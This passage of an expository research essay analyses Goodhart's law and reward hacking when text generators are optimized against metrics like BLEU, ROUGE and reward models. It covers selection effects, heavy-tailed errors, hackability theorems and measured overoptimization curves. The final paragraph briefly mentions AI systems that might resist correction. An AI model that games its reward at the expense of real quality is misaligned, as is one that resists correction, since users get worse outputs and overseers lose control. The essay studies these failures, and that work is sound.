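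Suppose one output in 10,000 is worthless but scores slightly higher than any good output. A validation study of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of including such an output, and that one output would hardly change the correlation. But a program that samples 10,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score will pick a worthless one 63% of the time.

### What a guarantee would require

A guarantee for the metric that matched the calibration theorems would have to cover every possible output. Let $M(y)$ be the metric score of an output and $Q(y)$ its quality on the same scale, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $d$. Call the output with the highest score $y_M$ and the best output $y_Q$. The quality lost by optimizing the metric is

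$$Q(y_Q)-Q(y_M) = \big[Q(y_Q)-M(y_Q)\big] + \big[M(y_Q)-M(y_M)\big] + \big[M(y_M)-Q(y_M)\big] \le 2d$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $y_M$ has the highest score, and the other two are each at most $d$. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest score, the loss is at most $2d+\varepsilon$. Stronger optimization would therefore improve this guarantee, as it does for a calibrated surrogate.

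Nobody can establish a useful $d$, because it is the largest error over all possible outputs, and rating a sample gives only a lower bound. Known examples already rule out a small $d$ for BLEU. In the cancelled-meeting example, the false translation A scored 0.52 and the correct translation B scored 0. Suppose their true quality is 0 and 1, respectively. Rescaling BLEU can't make $d$ small if it preserves the order of the scores. If both errors are at most $d$, A's rescaled score is at most $d$ and B's is at least $1-d$. A must still score at least as high as B, so $d$ is at least 1/2. The bound then allows a loss of 1, which is the whole scale.

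Learned metrics have the same problem. A language check stops MetricX from rewarding output in the wrong language, but it does not protect against errors that nobody has found yet.

A weaker guarantee is possible when selection is limited. Keeping the best of $n$ samples makes any given output at most $n$ times as probable as before. So if the metric's average absolute error is $e$ on the model's ordinary outputs, it is at most $ne$ on the selected ones. Researchers could estimate $e$ by having people rate a sample. With $e = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1 for the best of 10 and 1 for the best of 100, which is uninformative because no error on that scale can exceed 1. These limits describe the worst case, but the guarantee does weaken as optimization pressure rises.

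### A selection example

Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the metric equals quality plus an independent normal error with a mean of 0. For the metric to have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, about what Böhm and colleagues found for ROUGE on single summaries, the error needs a standard deviation of 3.2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output with score $m$, which in this case is

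$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\;m = 0.09\,m$$

The table shows what happens on average when a program keeps the output with the highest score.

| Outputs sampled | Score | Quality | Excess of score over quality | Quality with a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.46 | 4.7 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 0.75 | 7.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 0.97 | 9.8 | 3.24 |

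Quality keeps rising, but error makes up 91% of every additional point of score. On ordinary outputs, the metric's error averages zero at every level of quality, so the excess score comes from selection alone. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls this effect the optimizer's curse and credits it to Smith and Winkler (2006).

Someone who knew the two variances could multiply every score by 0.09 and correctly predict quality on average, so the gap widens partly because people take scores at face value. But rescaling doesn't change which output scores highest, so it can't recover the quality lost to a poor metric, and the best of 1,000 outputs still gains 0.97 instead of the 3.24 possible with a perfect metric.

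The metric also becomes less informative about quality among the outputs it scores highest. In this example, its correlation with quality is 0.30 over all outputs, 0.13 in the top tenth by score and 0.10 in the top hundredth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal distributions this correlation approaches zero, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the effect benign if quality still approaches its maximum, as it does here. A near-zero correlation among the highest-scoring outputs therefore does not show that optimization has stopped helping.

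### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality kept rising in the example because the errors were normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores can come almost entirely from error.

Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, and quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error has the same distribution, a score of 10 is 72 billion times as likely to come from 5 points of each as from average quality and an error of 10. If the error instead has a power-law distribution, with a density proportional to $x^{-4}$, average quality with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

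*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the average across all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

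Translation quality has an upper limit, because nobody can improve on a perfect translation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this case by letting quality vary evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold rises, expected quality increases and then stays constant if errors are exponentially distributed. If errors follow a power law, it increases at first and then falls back to the ordinary average.

On the way down, the metric has a negative correlation with quality among the selected outputs. Suppose the error's density is proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 3$. Among outputs of quality $g$ that score above a high threshold $m$, the average score is

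$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

This average is higher for worse outputs because a bad output needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, errors above a higher minimum exceed it by more on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from this case. If the overall correlation is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share of outputs than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive. The rule implies keeping about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and at least the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are alarming for text metrics, but they depend on the assumed power law, and with normal errors selection would still help.

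BLEU and ROUGE can't have truly heavy-tailed errors because their scores lie between 0 and 1. The top of BLEU's range is also fairly safe, since an output with a perfect score is nearly always a copy of the reference. In the ROUGE experiments, summaries deteriorated badly at scores around 0.4, far below the maximum. The tail theorems are more relevant to learned metrics, which can give a top score to text that resembles no reference.

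Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. They used one to score 16,000 chatbot-written texts, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but the highest reward they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. This suggests that the model's errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

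### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, independent errors can't explain why optimizing them has made text worse. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and quality are related. They give a small example in which quality is normal and the metric is exactly right, except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. For those, it adds a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A very high score then almost always belongs to an output from the middle group. Expected quality approaches 1 as the threshold rises, and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the middle group the best outputs are the likeliest to reach a high score.)

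An overall tendency for error to rise as quality falls is not enough to make quality decline. Majka and El-Mhamdi let error and quality be jointly normal, with variances $b$ and $a$ and covariance $c$. Above a high threshold $m$, expected quality is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m$$

The assumption that quality varies more than error is false in the selection example, where the error's variance is ten times that of quality. It is also stricter than necessary. If the metric and quality are jointly normal, expected quality changes with the metric at a rate equal to their covariance divided by the metric's variance, so any positive correlation is enough for expected quality to keep rising with the metric.

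For quality to rise and then fall as a metric score climbs, the relationship between the two must change at high scores. This could plausibly happen in summarization. A weak network can raise its ROUGE score by covering the article's main points, which readers also want. Once it has done that, the easiest way to gain more may be to break up sentences to fit in more matching words. The correlation between ROUGE and quality across ordinary summaries mostly reflects the first kind of improvement.

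In the worst theoretical cases, the error depends on quality and has heavy tails. In one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with low quality, and expected quality falls toward its minimum in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where a larger $b$ now means a lighter error tail. Doubling the threshold $m$ divides expected quality by 4 if $b=3$ and by 16 if $b=5$, so the lighter tail does more harm, the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected quality falls without limit, although the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality. Only its tail differs, and it is heaviest for the worst outputs. Two metrics whose errors have the same mean and variance can therefore behave very differently under optimization.

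### When a metric cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask what it would take to rule out harm altogether. They define hackability in terms of *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A text generator's policy is the full set of probabilities it assigns to outputs. A proxy is *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one has a higher expected proxy score and the other has a higher expected true value.

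"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. In this example, the proxy can leave rooms out without causing such a reversal only if the owner values them, taken together, no more than any single room it includes.

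Even that safety disappears once the system can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes a region where every probability can vary slightly in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all the policies exactly as the true objective does. For a text generator that can adjust all its probabilities freely, the metric must therefore be an increasing linear function of quality unless it is constant, so ranking every output correctly is not enough.

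Suppose three outputs have qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a metric scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. The metric ranks them correctly, but a system that always writes the middle output has an expected score of 0.9 and an expected quality of 0.5. A system that writes the best output 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time has an expected score and an expected quality of 0.8. Training that moved from the second system to the first would raise the score and lower quality.

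Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if all the policies are mixtures of the same two behaviors. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that BLEU or COMET is one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a much narrower guarantee for a corrected reward, covering only the optimized policy and a reference policy. This guarantee addresses the practical question of whether training has left the system worse than the reference policy.

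Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A hackable proxy may never cause harm, because training may not pass through the policies on which the two objectives disagree. In the example with three outputs, a system that fully maximized the metric would always write the best output. The definition also ignores the size of the damage. If the metric is never wrong by more than $d$, moving to a policy that scores higher on the metric can lower quality by at most $2d$, even if the metric is hackable.

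### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

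They measured optimization pressure by $D = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the original model. The gain in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(D) = D(\alpha - \beta D), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(D) = D(\alpha - \beta\log D)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at $D = \alpha/2\beta$ and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If quality peaked at 100 samples, the gain would be gone at around 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $D = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain disappears at 7.4 times the divergence.

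The $\alpha$ term matches the selection example. With normally distributed errors, quality grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, and therefore to $D$, and never falls. According to Gao and colleagues, this kind of noise explains why the $\alpha$ term grows less than the proxy, while the $\beta$ term comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ for both methods, so quality began to fall later.

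The best-of-n formula, which Gao and colleagues chose using data for up to 1,000 samples, also predicted the results well when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. However, the gold model was itself a proxy for human judgment, and they point out that their experiments don't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula fit well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

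Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, $N$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ allow a gain of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit, and more data raises it only very slowly.

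The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log N}$, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range of data. For the smallest reward model, $\log N$ fit almost equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 compared with 0.992, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Here too, no people rated the answers.

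### Do the two gaps differ in kind?

The contrast between a provable surrogate gap and an unprovable intention gap may be too simple. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that trained models never fully satisfy even their stated objective. Training stops short of the best fit, the data are finite and the model can't represent every function. Each of these adds an error to the excess risk, and in practice none of the three is exactly zero.

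Maier and colleagues acknowledge that all three errors would vanish with unlimited model capacity, representative data and computation. In practice, engineers can reduce them by spending more. But if the metric misjudges a certain kind of translation, there is no reason to expect a larger network trained on that metric for longer to make the same mistake less often. As Maier and colleagues note, a limit on the excess risk implies no limit on the distance from what the developer intended.

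The surrogate gap can also widen under optimization when a network overfits. Its score keeps rising on the training sentences but not on new ones, as happened with Google's English–German system. This is Goodhart's law with the training score as the proxy. In this case, however, a program can detect the problem within minutes by computing the metric on new test sentences.

Detecting the gap between metric and intention requires people, who can measure it after training by rating a random sample of the new outputs. Their ratings give an estimate of the outputs' average quality. Unlike an older correlation between the metric and human judgment, this estimate doesn't depend on the new outputs resembling earlier ones. But it applies only to the system that produced those outputs, so the team needs new ratings after further training. The ratings also miss false claims that the raters can't check.

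The two gaps therefore differ more in when people can measure them, and at what cost, than in whether they can. A formula for what readers want would remove the difference, because engineers could train on it directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they argue that a safe objective for very capable agents in complex environments would require an impractical amount of information from its designer. If researchers fix the pairs in advance, each human choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons supply less than 40 kilobytes. A summarizer has far fewer ways to cause harm than the agents in their theorems, so its objective may need much less information.

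### Finding the breaking point in advance

Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can predict the point at which optimization starts to do harm. They argue that this point depends on the tail of the distribution of the difference between proxy and goal, which nobody can know because nobody can write down the goal.

The claim holds for proof, because ratings of existing outputs can't prove anything about unrated outputs. But the argument doesn't rule out a good forecast. People can rate outputs without a formula for the goal, and researchers can fit a curve to those ratings. Gao and colleagues predicted a curve well beyond their data, and Aouad and colleagues propose setting the divergence limit according to the number of comparisons.

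These forecasts have weaknesses. Both teams could query their gold models as often as they liked, while human ratings are slow and noisy. Aouad and colleagues' rule also contains the unknown share $p$, and it specifies how the limit should grow with the data more clearly than what the limit should be. A smooth curve can also miss an abrupt change. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A curve fitted before a translation system learns to answer in the wrong language might not predict the change.

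Maier and colleagues also consider a harmful decline the plausible default for general-purpose AI. They think a proxy's errors are unlikely to have thinner tails than the goal, because people want many things that the proxy leaves out. The tail theorems don't establish this, since they cover only a few families of distributions. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, but a decline can still occur with light tails when error depends on quality.

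One remedy is to limit optimization, for example by stopping early to leave a safety margin. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their setting, restricting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. But choosing the right amount requires estimating where the harm begins. Without that estimate, a developer can't tell whether a margin is too small to be safe or so large that it gives up most of the benefit.

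A team training a translation or summarization model has less need to predict when further optimization will make the outputs worse. It can save versions of the model during training, have people rate outputs from each, and go back to an earlier version if the ratings fall. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that might resist correction, and passing that point with such a system could be irreversible.
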